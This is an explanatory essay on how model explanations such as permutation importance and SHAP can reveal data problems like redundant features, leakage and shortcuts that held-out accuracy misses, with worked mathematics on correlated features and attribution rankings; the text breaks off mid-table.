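# Using model explanations to find data problems that accuracy does not show

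## What it means for a data problem to spare accuracy and spoil an explanation

In machine learning, a predictive model is a rule that a computer fits to past examples and applies to new ones. An explanation describes what the model relies on, either for one prediction (a local explanation) or as a whole (a global one). People read explanations to decide whether to trust a model. A data problem is a defect in how someone collected, recorded, labelled, encoded or filled in the data. It can make an explanation useless or strange while leaving the model's accuracy unchanged or even raising it, so some people also read explanations to look for data problems.

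Suppose an ice cream seller fits a linear model of daily sales to data that record each day's temperature twice, in Celsius and in Fahrenheit. Sales rise by 18 cones for every degree Celsius. Since one degree Celsius equals 1.8 degrees Fahrenheit, the model can fit this with a weight of 18 on the Celsius column and 0 on the Fahrenheit column. Weights of 0 and 10, 9 and 5, or −18 and 20 work too. With the constant term adjusted for each pair, all four versions predict the same sales on every day, so no accuracy test can distinguish them. But their weights give different explanations of which column matters, and the negative Celsius weight in the last version suggests that a rise in Celsius temperature reduces sales.

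Elkhawaga, Abuelkheir and Reichert (2022), in *Explainability of Predictive Process Monitoring Results*, conclude that some data problems may spare the accuracy of predictions but harm the usefulness and consistency of explanations. They studied models that forecast how a running business case, such as a loan application or a traffic fine, will end. They call an explanation meaningful if it lets a reader identify patterns that are useful to the model and trace a prediction back to the inputs and how they were prepared. A consistent explanation gives the same features the same weights when the analyst repeats the query. Their event logs contained columns with a single value throughout, columns with up to 99% zeros, and two features, the hour and the time since midnight, that were perfectly correlated because both came from one timestamp. They rely on an earlier benchmark for accuracy and kept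 its settings.

### Held-out accuracy

A supervised model is a function that predicts a target from a list of features. *A Survey on the Explainability of Supervised Machine Learning* (Burkart and Huber, 2020) describes training as an optimization problem in which the algorithm looks for the function that minimizes a given measure of error on examples with known targets. A function that memorized those examples would also have a low error, so developers keep some examples out of training and score the model on them. This score is the model's held-out accuracy, a term that also covers related scores such as AUC (area under the curve). AUC is the probability that the model ranks a randomly chosen positive example above a randomly chosen negative one. It is 0.5 for random guessing and 1 for a perfect ranking.

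The held-out examples usually come from a random split of a single dataset. Testing on them exposes memorization but not a flaw that runs through the whole dataset, because the training examples and the held-out examples both have that flaw.

For a toy example in *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020) trained a small neural network to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons. In the training pictures, the stars were always at the top right or bottom left, and the moons at the top left or bottom right. At least three rules solve the task: going by shape, by location, or by the number of white pixels, since the moons were smaller. All three work equally well on test pictures with the same arrangement. The network had learned location, but the researchers could see this only when they tested it on pictures that broke the arrangement, where it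 did no better than guessing. They call a test set with the same origin as the training data i.i.d. (independent and identically distributed) and a systematically different one o.o.d. (out of distribution), and write that i.i.d. tests alone cannot distinguish the rules. Often no differently collected dataset exists, and the remaining option is to look at what the model relies on.

### Explanation methods

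Most explanation methods useful for finding data problems are feature attributions, which score each input feature by its contribution to the output.

Permutation importance is the simplest. The analyst shuffles one feature's values among the examples, which breaks any link between that feature and the target, and measures how much worse the model predicts:

importance of a feature = error after shuffling − error before shuffling

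*All Models are Wrong, but Many are Useful* (Fisher, Rudin and Dominici, 2018) divides the model's error after scrambling a feature by its error before, instead of subtracting one from the other. A value of 2 means that scrambling the feature doubles the error, and a value of 1 means that the model does not depend on the feature.

SHAP is a family of methods that divide a prediction among the features by Shapley values, a rule from game theory for sharing the proceeds of joint work. Write v(S) for the model's expected output when only the features in the set S are known. With two features A and B, the share of A is the average of what it adds when it comes first and what it adds when it comes last:

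share of A = ½ [v(A) − v(nothing)] + ½ [v(A and B) − v(B)]

With more features, the average runs over every possible order. The shares and a baseline add up to the prediction. To rank features for a whole model, analysts commonly average the absolute value of each feature's shares over many predictions. This average shows how much a feature matters, but not whether it pushes predictions up or down.

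A model cannot run with features missing, so the analyst must choose what to put in their place, and the formula does not show this choice. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026), a taxonomy of the methods, traces many failures of attribution to unstated choices of this sort. The choice does not always change the results much. In *Stable and Faithful Explanations for Knowledge Tracing*, Padi, Morampudi and colleagues (2026) applied two conventions for replacing missing features to models of students' answers. The rankings were nearly identical, with correlations of 0.989 and 0.996 on two datasets, though the sizes of the attributions agreed less well.

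Additive models need no separate attribution step. Chen, Tan and colleagues (2023), in *Missing Values and Imputation in Healthcare Data*, give the general form:

g(E[y]) = β₀ + f₁(x₁) + f₂(x₂) + … + fₚ(xₚ)

Here E[y] is the expected target, β₀ is a constant and g is a fixed conversion, for example from a probability to a logarithmic scale of risk. Each f is a shape function, a curve that shows how each value of one feature raises or lowers the prediction. Together the curves make up the model, so plotting them all leaves nothing out. (Some versions add a few terms for pairs of features, which analysts plot as colored grids.) The Explainable Boosting Machine, or EBM, builds its curves from many small decision trees. Trees can follow abrupt jumps that a smooth curve would flatten, which is useful when a data problem causes the jump.

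A single pixel means little, so an attribution for an image is usually a heat map, a layer of color over the picture that marks the areas with the most influence on the output. Burkart and Huber mention two techniques for deep networks. Sensitivity analysis measures how much the output changes when a pixel changes slightly. It can make an important region look irrelevant if the output has levelled off, because small changes then have no effect. Layer-wise relevance propagation passes the output score backwards through the network until each pixel has a share of it.

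### Three accuracy patterns

Redundant features are the standard example of a data problem that leaves accuracy unchanged but makes an explanation misleading. *Permutation Importance with Multicollinear or Correlated Features*, a worked example from the Python library scikit-learn, trains a random forest (a large set of decision trees that vote) on measurements of breast tumors, many of them strongly correlated. The forest reaches 0.97 accuracy on the test set, yet shuffling any single feature lowers accuracy by at most 0.012. Taken literally, this would mean that no feature matters much to a highly accurate model. A new forest trained on only one feature from each correlated group also reaches 0.97, so accuracy does not reveal the redundancy.

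Surplus features can also lower accuracy. *When Data Quality Issues Collide* (2025), a study of models that predict software defects, found that irrelevant features cut performance sharply once they passed a critical proportion, most of all for decision trees and random forests. A neural network's performance barely changed until the irrelevant features vastly outnumbered the informative ones. Accuracy therefore stays the same with moderate amounts of redundancy or clutter, but the point at which it starts to fall depends on the type of model.

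Other problems inflate the test score above what the model will achieve in use. One of these is leakage, where the inputs contain information about the answer that would not be available when the model is used. *Leakage and the Reproducibility Crisis in ML-based Science* (Kapoor and Narayanan, 2022) defines leakage slightly more broadly, as a spurious relationship between inputs and target that arises from collection, sampling or preprocessing. The relationship is absent from the population being studied, so the score is usually too high. The paper gathers reviews from 17 scientific fields that found such errors in 329 papers, and sorts the errors into eight types. One study used anti-hypertensive drugs as a feature for predicting hypertension.

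Shortcuts inflate accuracy in a similar way. *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024) calls a correlation spurious if it links the target to a feature that is irrelevant to the intended task, and calls it a shortcut if a model bases its decisions on it. Some spurious correlations exist in the world. Water birds, for example, do appear mostly in front of water, though the background does not make something a water bird. Others come from the sampling, for instance if only the pictures of water birds carry a photographer's signature. A model may rely on such a cue instead of the bird because the cue is easier to learn or less noisy, and the usual training objective does not specify which of the two the developers intended it to use.

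Padi and colleagues describe a leak in one release of a standard dataset from the tutoring platform ASSISTments. Their models predict whether a student will answer the next question correctly. In that release, a question tagged with several skills appeared as several rows, all with the same correctness label. One feature averaged the student's ten most recent answers, and for a repeated row those included the answer the model had to predict. Of 459,208 rows, 176,103 were repeats. On the repeats, the feature alone separated right answers from wrong ones with an AUC of 0.965, compared with 0.674 on first copies. Removing the duplicates lowered the model's AUC.

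A leak inflates held-out accuracy only if the test set also contains it, and can lower accuracy if only the training set does. In an earlier version of the same project, the difficulty of a skill was computed for each training row as the share of correct answers among all *other* rows for that skill. If 60 of 100 answers are correct, a row with a correct answer gets 59/99 and a row with a wrong answer gets 60/99, so the value reveals the label exactly. The trees learned to use this difference, which was absent from the test rows, and AUC fell from about 0.77 to about 0.63.

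Overall accuracy can hide a serious error that affects only a few cases. If a model errs on 10% of 10,000 patients and a defect raises the error rate to 40% for a group of 100, the overall rate rises only to 10.3%, a change that is easy to mistake for noise. Imputation, the filling in of missing values, can produce this pattern. Chen and colleagues found a case in intensive-care data where the patients at risk of wrong predictions were those whose true reading was near the value used to fill gaps. They point out that correcting such a fault changes accuracy very little, so a developer who judges every change by its effect on accuracy has no reason to keep the correction.

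### Three ways an explanation loses meaning

An explanation can be *unstable*, meaning that it changes when the analyst retrains the model on the same data or a slightly different sample. This often happens because of the Rashomon effect, in which many models predict about equally well but rely on different features. Fisher and colleagues define the Rashomon set as all models of a given class whose expected error exceeds that of a reference model by no more than a small tolerance ε. The four ice cream models belong to one such set even when ε is zero. Each set of weights describes its own model accurately, but a reader would be wrong to take it for a fact about ice cream, because training could have produced one of the others.

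An explanation can also *spread or misplace credit*. In the breast tumor example, when one measurement is shuffled, the model can still get much the same information from the others correlated with it, so permutation importance gives almost no credit to any of them. Correlation can also cause the opposite error, too much credit. Shuffling only the Fahrenheit column would pair 35 °C with 40 °F, and the model would have to guess the sales for an impossible day. *Unrestricted Permutation forces Extrapolation* (2019) shows that permutation methods put significant weight on such predictions and can be highly misleading as a result. *Statistically Valid Variable Importance Assessment through Conditional Permutations* (2023) shows that, in the linear case with a fixed training set, a feature that has no effect of its own but is correlated with others keeps some importance however large the test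 set grows.

Finally, an explanation can *correctly describe reliance on something that makes no sense*, as when an image classifier recognizes horses by a watermark. In a numerical example from Padi and colleagues, the average of recent answers had a mean absolute SHAP value of 1.384 on the data with duplicate rows, the highest of thirteen features. On the rebuilt data, its value was 0.213, the fifth highest. The first figure was correct, since the model did rely on the leak. It is less clear that SHAP found the problem, because the paper attributes the discovery in one place to checking each feature's AUC on its own, and in another to removing features and retraining.

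Only in this last situation does the explanation accurately describe a bad model, so the repair is different. If an explanation is unstable or misplaces credit, the model may still predict well for the right reasons, and it can be enough to drop redundant features, as in the scikit-learn example, or to change the explanation method. If the model relies on a leak or a watermark, the data need correcting and the model needs retraining, because a different explanation method would only describe the same fault again or hide it. A stable explanation does not rule out a leak, because a model will usually find a strong one on every training run.

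### Common data problems and their signs

Each accuracy pattern tends to occur with a particular failure of explanation. Redundant features, which leave accuracy unchanged, mostly lead to unstable explanations and misplaced credit. When accuracy is inflated or conceals errors in a small group, the explanation more often correctly shows the model relying on something that makes no sense. Some problems may not appear in explanations. Kapoor and Narayanan cite a study of autism that excluded borderline cases, which are the hardest to diagnose. A model tested without those cases can rely on the right features and still have an inflated score, and explaining the model would not reveal the problem because it lies in the choice of test cases.

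| Data problem | Held-out accuracy | Sign it may leave in an explanation | Example from |
|---|---|---|---|
| One quantity in two columns, such as hour and time since midnight | Unchanged | Credit split between the columns; order of features changes between runs | Elkhawaga and colleagues |
| Columns that are constant or almost all zeros | Usually unchanged; lower if useless columns dominate | No credit for a constant column; credit that rests on very few examples for a sparse one | Elkhawaga and colleagues |
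| Several rows for one event, with a shared label | Inflated | A summary of past events far ahead of other features | Padi and colleagues |
| An encoding that contains the row's own label, in training rows only | Lower | One encoded feature with a very large share of the credit | Padi and colleagues |
| An input that gives away the answer, such as a drug for the disease | Inflated | A dominant feature that nobody would know in time | Kapoor and Narayanan |
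| Imputation or feature selection on training and test data together | Inflated | Possibly none | Kapoor and Narayanan |
| Test set without the difficult cases | Inflated | Possibly none | Kapoor and Narayanan |
| A signature or background tied to one class of images | Inflated | Heat map bright outside the object | *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* |
| Gaps filled with the feature's mean | Hidden group error | Narrow dip or spike in the shape function at the mean | Chen and colleagues |
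| Gaps coded as zero | Unchanged while the coding lasts; wrong for later cases with real values | Implausible risk at zero, and a flat stretch where the data have no examples | Chen and colleagues |

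## Mathematical results on redundant features

Redundant columns are the easiest data problem to analyze mathematically. It takes only a few lines of algebra to show why they leave accuracy unchanged and why credit for a prediction can shift from one column to another.

### Exact copies

Suppose a target y always equals 2x, and the dataset contains x twice, as x₁ and x₂. A linear model predicts w₁x₁ + w₂x₂, which equals (w₁ + w₂)x, so the model is perfect whenever its weights add up to 2. The weights (2, 0), (1, 1) and (5, −3) therefore give identical predictions.

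Now shuffle x₁ alone. Each row receives a value x′ from some other row, and the model predicts w₁x′ + w₂x. Subtracting the target leaves an error of w₁(x′ − x). If x has variance s², the squared difference between two unrelated values averages 2s², so

rise in squared error = 2s²w₁²

The same formula with w₂ holds for x₂. If the analyst shuffles both columns together, so that each row receives both values from the same other row, the error is (w₁ + w₂)(x′ − x). The weights always add up to 2, so the rise is 8s² for every version of the model.

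| Weights | Shuffle x₁ only | Shuffle x₂ only | Shuffle both together |
|---|---|---|---|
| (2, 0) | 8s² | 0 | 8s² |
| (1, 1) | 2s² | 2s² | 8s² |
| (5, −3) | 50s² | 18s² | 8s² |

With weights of (1, 1), the two separate scores add up to half the joint score. With (5, −3), they add up to more than eight times the joint score. These results are a special case of a formula that Fisher and colleagues prove for the shuffling error of any linear model. The table gives differences instead of the ratios they usually use, because the original error is zero.

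SHAP values divide credit between duplicate features as arbitrarily as the weights do. In a linear model with independent features, a feature's SHAP value is its weight times the difference between its value and its mean. Bordt and von Luxburg (2023), in *From Shapley Values to Generalized Additive Models and back*, prove that the common "interventional" version recovers the separate terms of an additive model even when the features depend on one another. So on a day when x is one unit above its mean, x₁ and x₂ receive 2 and 0, 1 and 1, or 5 and −3, and each pair is correct for its own model. Conditional Shapley values would credit both copies equally in all three models, but Enouen and Liu (2025), in *INSTASHAP*, prove that such values cannot distinguish features that duplicate each other from features that work in combination.

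Developers often add a penalty on large weights to the training objective, and this can determine which version training produces. Ridge regression penalizes the sum of the squared weights, which is 4 for (2, 0), 2 for (1, 1) and 34 for (5, −3). For a given total, equal weights have the smallest sum of squares, so ridge always gives the two columns equal weights. With a penalty of strength λ, each weight is 2s²/(2s² + λ), slightly below 1 if λ is small. The lasso penalizes the sum of the absolute weights, which is 2 for (2, 0), 2 for (1, 1) and 8 for (5, −3). It rules out weights of opposite sign, but all other splits of the same total have the same penalty, so the result depends on details of the fitting algorithm. Ridge gives a repeatable result because its penalty favors equal weights, and those weights don't indicate which column was the original.

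### Near copies

Two thermometers on the same wall will not agree exactly. Take two features with mean 0, variance 1 and correlation r, and fit a linear model by least squares to n rows whose target has noise of variance σ². In a large sample, the standard formula for the uncertainty of the weights gives

variance of each weight = σ² / [n(1 − r²)]

covariance of the two weights = −rσ² / [n(1 − r²)]

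The covariance is negative because an overestimate of one weight tends to come with an underestimate of the other. The variances of the sum and the difference follow:

variance of w₁ + w₂ = 2σ² / [n(1 + r)]

variance of w₁ − w₂ = 2σ² / [n(1 − r)]

As r approaches 1, the variances of each weight and of the difference between the weights grow without limit. The variance of their sum falls towards σ²/n.

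| Correlation r | Each weight | Sum of weights | Difference of weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| 0.9 | 5.3 | 1.05 | 20 |
| 0.99 | 50 | 1.01 | 200 |
| 0.999 | 500 | 1.00 | 2,000 |

*(Variances in units of σ²/n.)*

To see why accuracy does not suffer, rewrite the prediction:

w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ = ½(w₁ + w₂)(x₁ + x₂) + ½(w₁ − w₂)(x₁ − x₂)

The difference between the two weights is estimated badly, but it multiplies x₁ − x₂, which is almost zero when the features nearly agree. On new data with the same correlation, the large estimation error and the small multiplier cancel exactly, so errors in the weights add 2σ²/n to the expected squared error of a prediction for any correlation r. A held-out test therefore gives the same result for two nearly identical columns as for two unrelated ones.

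The cancellation lasts only as long as the correlation does. If the features have correlation r in training and r₀ in use, errors in the weights add

(σ²/n) × [(1 + r₀)/(1 + r) + (1 − r₀)/(1 − r)]

With r = 0.99 and r₀ = 0, this is about 100σ²/n, or 50 times its value on the original data. A random split of one dataset cannot reveal this increase, because both parts have the original correlation.

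In the example with exact copies, if the second thermometer begins to read d degrees too high, a model's predictions shift by w₂d. The shift is zero for the model with weights (2, 0), d for (1, 1) and −3d for (5, −3). So even if a strange weight of −3 is an accident of training, it can be used to predict how that model will fail.

### The Rashomon effect

When two features are near copies, many models are also almost equally good. If each feature has variance 1, moving an amount t of weight from x₂ to x₁ raises the expected squared error by 2(1 − r)t². At r = 0.99, moving half a unit of weight raises the error by 0.005.

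Leo Breiman named this situation the Rashomon effect in 2001, after Akira Kurosawa's 1950 film, in which four witnesses describe the same encounter differently. According to Fisher and colleagues, Breiman was concerned that when many models fit the data well, it is unclear which one to interpret. He suggested combining them into one larger model. Fisher and colleagues object that many combinations may be equally good, so it may be just as unclear which combination to interpret.

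"All Models are Wrong, but Many are Useful" proposes reporting a feature's importance as a range. *Model reliance* is the permutation importance of a feature in one fixed model. *Model class reliance* is the lowest and highest reliance among all models in the Rashomon set. If the highest value is low, no good model relies much on the feature, and a developer can discard it with little loss of accuracy. If the lowest value is high, every good model depends on it.

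For the exact copies, neither conclusion follows. One perfect linear model gives x₁ a weight of zero, so the range of reliance on x₁ starts at zero, and it has no upper end if the weights are unlimited. If the developer allows only weights whose squares add up to at most 34, the perfect models run from weights of (−3, 5) to (5, −3), and reliance on x₁ runs from 0 to 50s². The definition also applies to groups of features. For x₁ and x₂ as a group, the range is the single value 8s², so every perfect model relies on the pair to the same degree.

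Another common test of importance is to delete a feature, retrain the model, and compare the errors. If the data contains two copies of a feature, deleting either one doesn't change the error, so the test makes both look useless even though deleting both would make the model much less accurate. Fisher and colleagues point out that this test compares two different models, so it doesn't measure how much either model relies on the feature.

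They applied their range to COMPAS, a commercial score used in US courts to predict whether a defendant will reoffend. Because the model was secret, they studied a broad class of models that could predict its scores. They concluded that race, sex and possible stand-ins for them were probably not the dominant factors. This conclusion assumes that at least one of the substitute models that perform well relies on those features as much as COMPAS does. The range is practical to compute for linear models and some of their extensions, but how to compute it for neural networks was still an open problem when they wrote.

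### A theorem about rankings

Many analysts reduce an explanation to a feature ranking. Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026) prove in *The Attribution Impossibility* that when features are redundant, no ranking can have three desirable properties at once. Suppose every trained model f gives each feature j a nonnegative attribution φⱼ(f), such as its mean absolute SHAP value.

- A ranking is *faithful* to a model if it puts j above k whenever φⱼ(f) is larger than φₖ(f).
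- It is *stable* if it is the same for every model that training might produce.
- It is *complete* if it puts one feature above the other in every pair.

The theorem assumes a condition called the Rashomon property, which means that for any two features j and k in a correlated group, j gets more credit than k in some model f and less in another model f′. The exact copies have this property, since (2, 0) and (0, 2) are both perfect models.

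The proof is by contradiction. A complete ranking must place either j or k ahead of the other, so suppose it places j ahead. By stability, it also places j ahead for the model f′. But f′ gives more credit to k, so a ranking faithful to f′ must place k ahead. If the ranking places k ahead instead, the same argument works with f.

Caraker and colleagues checked the theorem with Lean 4, a program that verifies every step of a formal proof. The core result needs no assumption beyond the Rashomon property. While writing the full formal version, which contains 305 theorems and lemmas, they found two contradictions in their initial assumptions.

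Under the definition of faithfulness given above, the theorem does not need completeness. Faithfulness to model f requires ranking j above k, and faithfulness to model f′ requires ranking k above j. No single ranking can do both, and a tie would also violate the definition. Caraker and colleagues present the theorem as a choice of any two properties out of three, which makes sense only if a faithful ranking need not order every pair, as long as it never reverses the model's order. The proof also works for this weaker definition, but then it needs completeness. The weaker definition is the one that matters in practice, because it allows a stable ranking with ties.

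In an appendix, Caraker and colleagues compare their result with Arrow's theorem on voting and grant that Arrow's is much deeper, since a fixed ranking obviously cannot agree with models that conflict. Their result therefore depends mainly on the assumption that models do conflict. To support it, they show that if two features are interchangeable in the data, swapping their roles in any good model gives an equally good model with the two attributions exchanged.

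They also state at one point that any correlation above zero makes the conflict inevitable for ordinary training methods. This is too strong, because their argument requires both orders to be equally likely, and correlation alone does not ensure that. Their own experiments measured the flip rate, which is how often retrained models disagree about the order. In data on breast tumors, the perimeter and area of the largest cell nuclei have a correlation of 0.98 and similar importance, and their flip rate was 48%, close to the maximum of 50%. Average area and a measure of concavity have a correlation of 0.82 but differ in importance, and their flip rate was 2%. In data from the loan company Lending Club, three pairs of features had correlations between 0.50 and 0.86, and none was unstable.

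Some of the instability in the tumor data came from the design of the experiment, which changed the test set along with the random seed. With the training and test sets fixed, 102 of the 435 feature pairs had a flip rate above 10%, down from 162. It is also unclear how different two features must be for their order to be stable. For features with a correlation of 0.9 and true weights 0.2 apart, the paper reports a flip rate of 48% in one simulation and zero in another.

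### Boosted trees and the first feature chosen

Gradient boosting builds a model from many small decision trees, fitting each new tree to the errors left by the earlier ones. When two features, A and B, are nearly identical, a tiny accidental difference decides which one the first tree uses. Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026) argue in *First-Mover Bias in Gradient Boosting Explanations* that this choice reinforces itself. If the first tree splits on A, it removes part of the signal that A and B share. Both features are then less useful, but the remaining errors slightly favor A because the tree divided the data at a value of A. Later trees split on A a little more often, and A's advantage over B grows.

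*The Attribution Impossibility* turns this idea into a number. Once A has explained what it can, the part of B that A does not determine has variance 1 − r². Caraker and colleagues assume that the trees choose A and B in the proportion 1 to 1 − r². Over T trees this gives

splits on A = T / (2 − r²)

splits on B = (1 − r²)T / (2 − r²)

If credit is proportional to the number of splits, A receives 1/(1 − r²) times as much credit as B. With 100 trees and r = 0.9, the counts are about 84 and 16, a ratio of 5.26. (The variance of a single weight in a linear model contains the same expression but is a different quantity.) The computer check covers the algebra that follows from the split counts, but the counts are assumptions and cannot be correct for larger groups. For five features with r = 0.9, they add up to 148 splits, although 100 trees with one split each have only 100.

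To test the ratio, they trained models with the boosting library XGBoost on 2,000 rows of artificial data, using 100 trees and 30 random seeds. The data had ten features in two correlated groups of five.

| Correlation r | Predicted ratio | Single-split trees | Trees of depth 3 | Trees of depth 6 | Trees of depth 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 1.10 | 1.28 | 1.19 | 1.65 | 2.23 |
| 0.5 | 1.33 | 1.32 | 1.26 | 1.67 | 2.25 |
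| 0.7 | 1.96 | 1.42 | 1.24 | 1.74 | 2.28 |
| 0.9 | 5.26 | 1.99 | 1.30 | 1.90 | 2.49 |
| 0.95 | 10.26 | 2.16 | 1.32 | 2.03 | 2.62 |

The measured imbalance mostly grows with correlation, as predicted, but at high correlations it is far smaller than the formula predicts. Caraker and colleagues attribute the gap to the fact that a single split captures only a fraction 2/π, or about 64%, of the variance of a normally distributed feature. Replacing r² with 0.64r² lowers the prediction at r = 0.9 to about 2.1, close to the measured 1.99. But the corrected formula no longer grows without limit, and gives a ratio of only about 2.8 even for exact copies. It also does not fit trees of depth 10, where the ratio is already above 2 at a correlation of 0.3. Caraker and colleagues describe their formulas as order-of-magnitude predictions, and at r = 0.95 the uncorrected one is off by a factor of almost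 five.

Better evidence for the mechanism itself comes from Caraker and colleagues' paper on first-mover bias. Using five equally important features with a correlation of 0.9, they varied the number of trees and kept everything else fixed. In a single boosted model, the top feature's share of the credit rose steadily as they added trees. The share stayed flat when they divided the same total number of trees among independently trained models and averaged the results. A larger model can therefore have a less reproducible explanation. On a scale where 1 means that feature rankings agree perfectly across repeated runs, a single model with about 15,000 trees scored 0.938, compared with 0.958 for an ordinary tuned model.

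A random forest trains its trees independently, so no early choice influences a later one. *The Attribution Impossibility* argues that the ratio in a forest approaches 1 as the number of trees grows. For the lasso, it states that the ratio is infinite at any positive correlation, because the penalty keeps one feature from each group and sets the others to zero. Caraker and colleagues tested neither claim experimentally, and the lasso claim does not hold in general. With exact copies, keeping one and keeping both give the same value of the lasso objective. With near copies that contribute equally, and unlimited data, the objective is symmetric and has a single minimum, so the two weights must be equal. In a small sample, accidental differences can lead the lasso to drop one.

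### Fixed models and retrained models

The theorem concerns a set of possible models, so someone who audits a single deployed model can ignore stability and rank the features exactly as that model uses them. Caraker and colleagues accept this. They note that a fixed procedure with a fixed seed gives a reproducible ranking, and that problems arise when someone retrains or compares models.

This limits what the theorem implies for audits. Caraker and colleagues write that an audit for hidden discrimination can amount to a coin flip if a stand-in for a protected trait is collinear with a harmless feature. Two auditors who examine models trained with different seeds may reach opposite conclusions, and each may be right about the model they examined. Their disagreement undermines claims about the training procedure or the data, but not claims about what the deployed model does, which is usually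 what a person affected by a decision wants to know.

Many businesses retrain their models routinely, though, and then the instability has practical consequences. Caraker and colleagues simulated a lender with 10,000 applications and five correlated types of income, such as salary and bonus. They trained 25 models with different seeds. For 43% of the 6,602 rejected applicants, the main reason for the rejection depended on which model was used. Each reason might accurately describe the model that produced it, but it would be misleading to tell an applicant that the obstacle was a low bonus rather than a low salary.

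A ranking can also be unstable even if it is the same for every seed. When Caraker and colleagues switched off XGBoost's random sampling of rows and columns, training was no longer random, so all 50 seeds produced the same ranking. When they kept the seed fixed and trained on different random subsets containing 80% of the rows, 45 pairs of features were unstable. An analyst who looks for redundant columns by retraining should therefore vary the data as well as the seed. Two features that keep changing places are probably near substitutes for that model, in which case the instability is a useful clue to the structure of the data. Caraker and colleagues found at least one correlated pair with a flip rate above 10% in 68% of 77 public datasets, so such clues would be common.

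### Averaging, ties and groups

One remedy is to train several models independently and average their attributions. If a feature's attribution has variance v from one model to the next, its average over M models has variance v/M. Interchangeable features drift towards a tie, and features with a small real difference eventually settle into an order. To keep the chance of a wrong order at 5%, Caraker and colleagues calculate that an analyst needs

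M = 2.71 × σ²/Δ²

models, where Δ is the average gap between the two attributions and σ is the standard deviation of that gap. For perimeter and area in the tumor data, Δ/σ is about 0.15, so M is about 120. In their experiment the flip rate was 45% for single models and 30% for averages of 25. They report no flips at all for averages of 50, but they had trained only 50 models, so each average probably contained the same ones. Their own theory implies a rate of about 14%.

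The full version of the averaging method, called DASH, trains 200 models with varied settings, discards the weak ones, selects up to 30 that use different features, and averages their SHAP values. Most of the benefit comes from training the models independently. On artificial data with a correlation of 0.9, DASH and a plain average over random seeds both scored about 0.98 for agreement between runs. On the tumor data, DASH scored 0.925, the plain average 0.862, and a single tuned model 0.376.

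Averaging attributions requires training several models, and the result may not describe any one of them. The average of (2, 0) and (0, 2) is (1, 1), although neither model uses both columns. The result also depends on whether absolute values are taken before averaging. For models with weights (5, −3) and (−3, 5), averaging the signed attributions gives 1 and 1. Taking absolute values first gives 4 and 4, which greatly overstates two columns whose combined weight is 2. *First-Mover Bias in Gradient Boosting Explanations* averages signed values, while *The Attribution Impossibility* averages absolute ones. An average over seeds still depends on a single dataset. If one of two interchangeable features happens to fit the sample slightly better, enough averaging will reliably rank it first, but a new sample may reverse the order.

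An analyst can also decline to rank features whose attributions are too close. For pairs that look doubtful after five models, Caraker and colleagues suggest training five more, dividing the average gap between the two attributions by its standard error, and reporting a tie if the result is below 1.96. If it is close to 1.96, they train another 15 models before deciding. This leaves some pairs unranked. In one of their comparisons, a method that ranked features only when their confidence intervals did not overlap had a flip rate of 3.1% at r = 0.9, against 18.7% for single models, but it ranked only about 22 of 40 pairs. With as few as ten models, a tie may also just mean that more models are needed to detect a real difference.

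The third option is to report one number for the whole group. Joint shuffling gave 8s² for every version of the model with exact copies, without retraining. For SHAP, the analyst should sum the group's signed values before taking the absolute value. The group then receives 2 per unit of x in all three models, whereas summing absolute values would give 8 for the model with weights (5, −3). Someone must still choose the groups, and a list of pairwise correlations can miss a column that is the sum of several others. Joint shuffling also breaks any connection between the group and the features outside it, so the model may still have to predict on impossible combinations of values.

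A group score does not show how much the model relies on each column, which can be a serious loss when looking for a data problem. If one thermometer is sound and the other has started to drift, the reader needs to know how much the model relies on the drifting one, but the joint score is the same whether the drifting one's weight is 0 or −3. For debugging a deployed model, Caraker and colleagues recommend showing that model's own SHAP values, with a warning about instability, next to the average over many models.

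## When an odd explanation points to the data and when it does not

Suppose an explanation of the ice cream seller's model ranks wind speed far above temperature. The cause may be a data problem, if staff entered a wind speed of zero whenever the stall was closed. The relation may be surprising but true, if wind drives people off the beach and past the stall. The explanation method may have produced the ranking, if it ran the model on kinds of weather that never occur. Or the ranking may be due to chance in training, if humidity carries much the same information as wind and another random seed would have put humidity first.

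An odd explanation is therefore only evidence of a data problem, and its strength depends on how often sound data produce the same oddity:

odds of a data problem afterwards = odds before × (chance of the oddity with a data problem ÷ chance without one)

Suppose one dataset in ten has a serious defect, and 80% of defective datasets and 20% of sound ones lead to an odd explanation. An odd explanation then raises the odds of a defect from 1:9 to 4:9, so the data are at fault in only about 31% of the odd cases. An analyst can raise that share by learning which oddities arise from sound data and ruling them out.

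### True to the model or true to the data

Shapley values can give two different explanations for the same model and data, depending on how the analyst fills in the features treated as unknown. *Interventional* values draw them from the whole dataset, regardless of the known features, while *conditional* values draw them only from cases that match the known features. The two agree if the features are independent. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* describes the choice between them as often the most consequential in the method when features are dependent.

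Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019), in *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI*, work through a model that outputs x₁ and ignores x₂. Both features are 0 or 1, each half of the time, and x₂ always equals x₁. For an example in which both are 1, the calculation runs as follows, with v for the expected output:

| | Interventional | Conditional |
|---|---|---|
| v(nothing known) | ½ | ½ |
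| v(x₁ known) | 1 | 1 |
| v(x₂ known) | ½ | 1 |
| v(both known) | 1 | 1 |
| Share of x₁ | ½ | ¼ |
| Share of x₂ | 0 | ¼ |

The columns differ only in v(x₂ known). In the conditional version, knowing that x₂ is 1 means that x₁ is also 1, so the expected output rises to 1. The interventional version breaks the link between the features, so knowing x₂ does not change the expected output. The unused copy therefore gets half the credit in the conditional version and none in the interventional version.

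Janzing and colleagues argue for the interventional version because a program's inputs cause its output, whatever the causal relationships in the outside world, and setting x₂ by hand does not change that output. They also compared both versions with the known contributions in linear models of smartphone sensor data, and the interventional values were closer. This result was almost guaranteed, because they defined a feature's true contribution as its weight times its distance from the mean, which is the interventional Shapley value for a linear model.

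Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020), in *True to the Model or True to the Data?*, argue that the choice between interventional and conditional Shapley values depends on the question. A rejected loan applicant wants to know what the bank's model responds to. When the researchers set applicants' features to average values in the order of their Shapley values, the interventional order lowered the predicted risk of default far more than the conditional order did. A biologist cares more about which genes matter than about any one model. To test this case, the researchers took real gene measurements from leukemia patients and simulated a drug response that depended on 40 of 1,000 genes. A lasso model tends to pick one gene from a correlated group, and conditional values recovered more of the 40 because they also gave credit to genes the lasso had left out. Interventional values did about as well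 with a model that spreads its weights over correlated genes. That model took seconds to fit, while the conditional calculation took six hours.

For data problems, the two versions are useful in different situations:

| Data problem | Interventional values | Conditional values |
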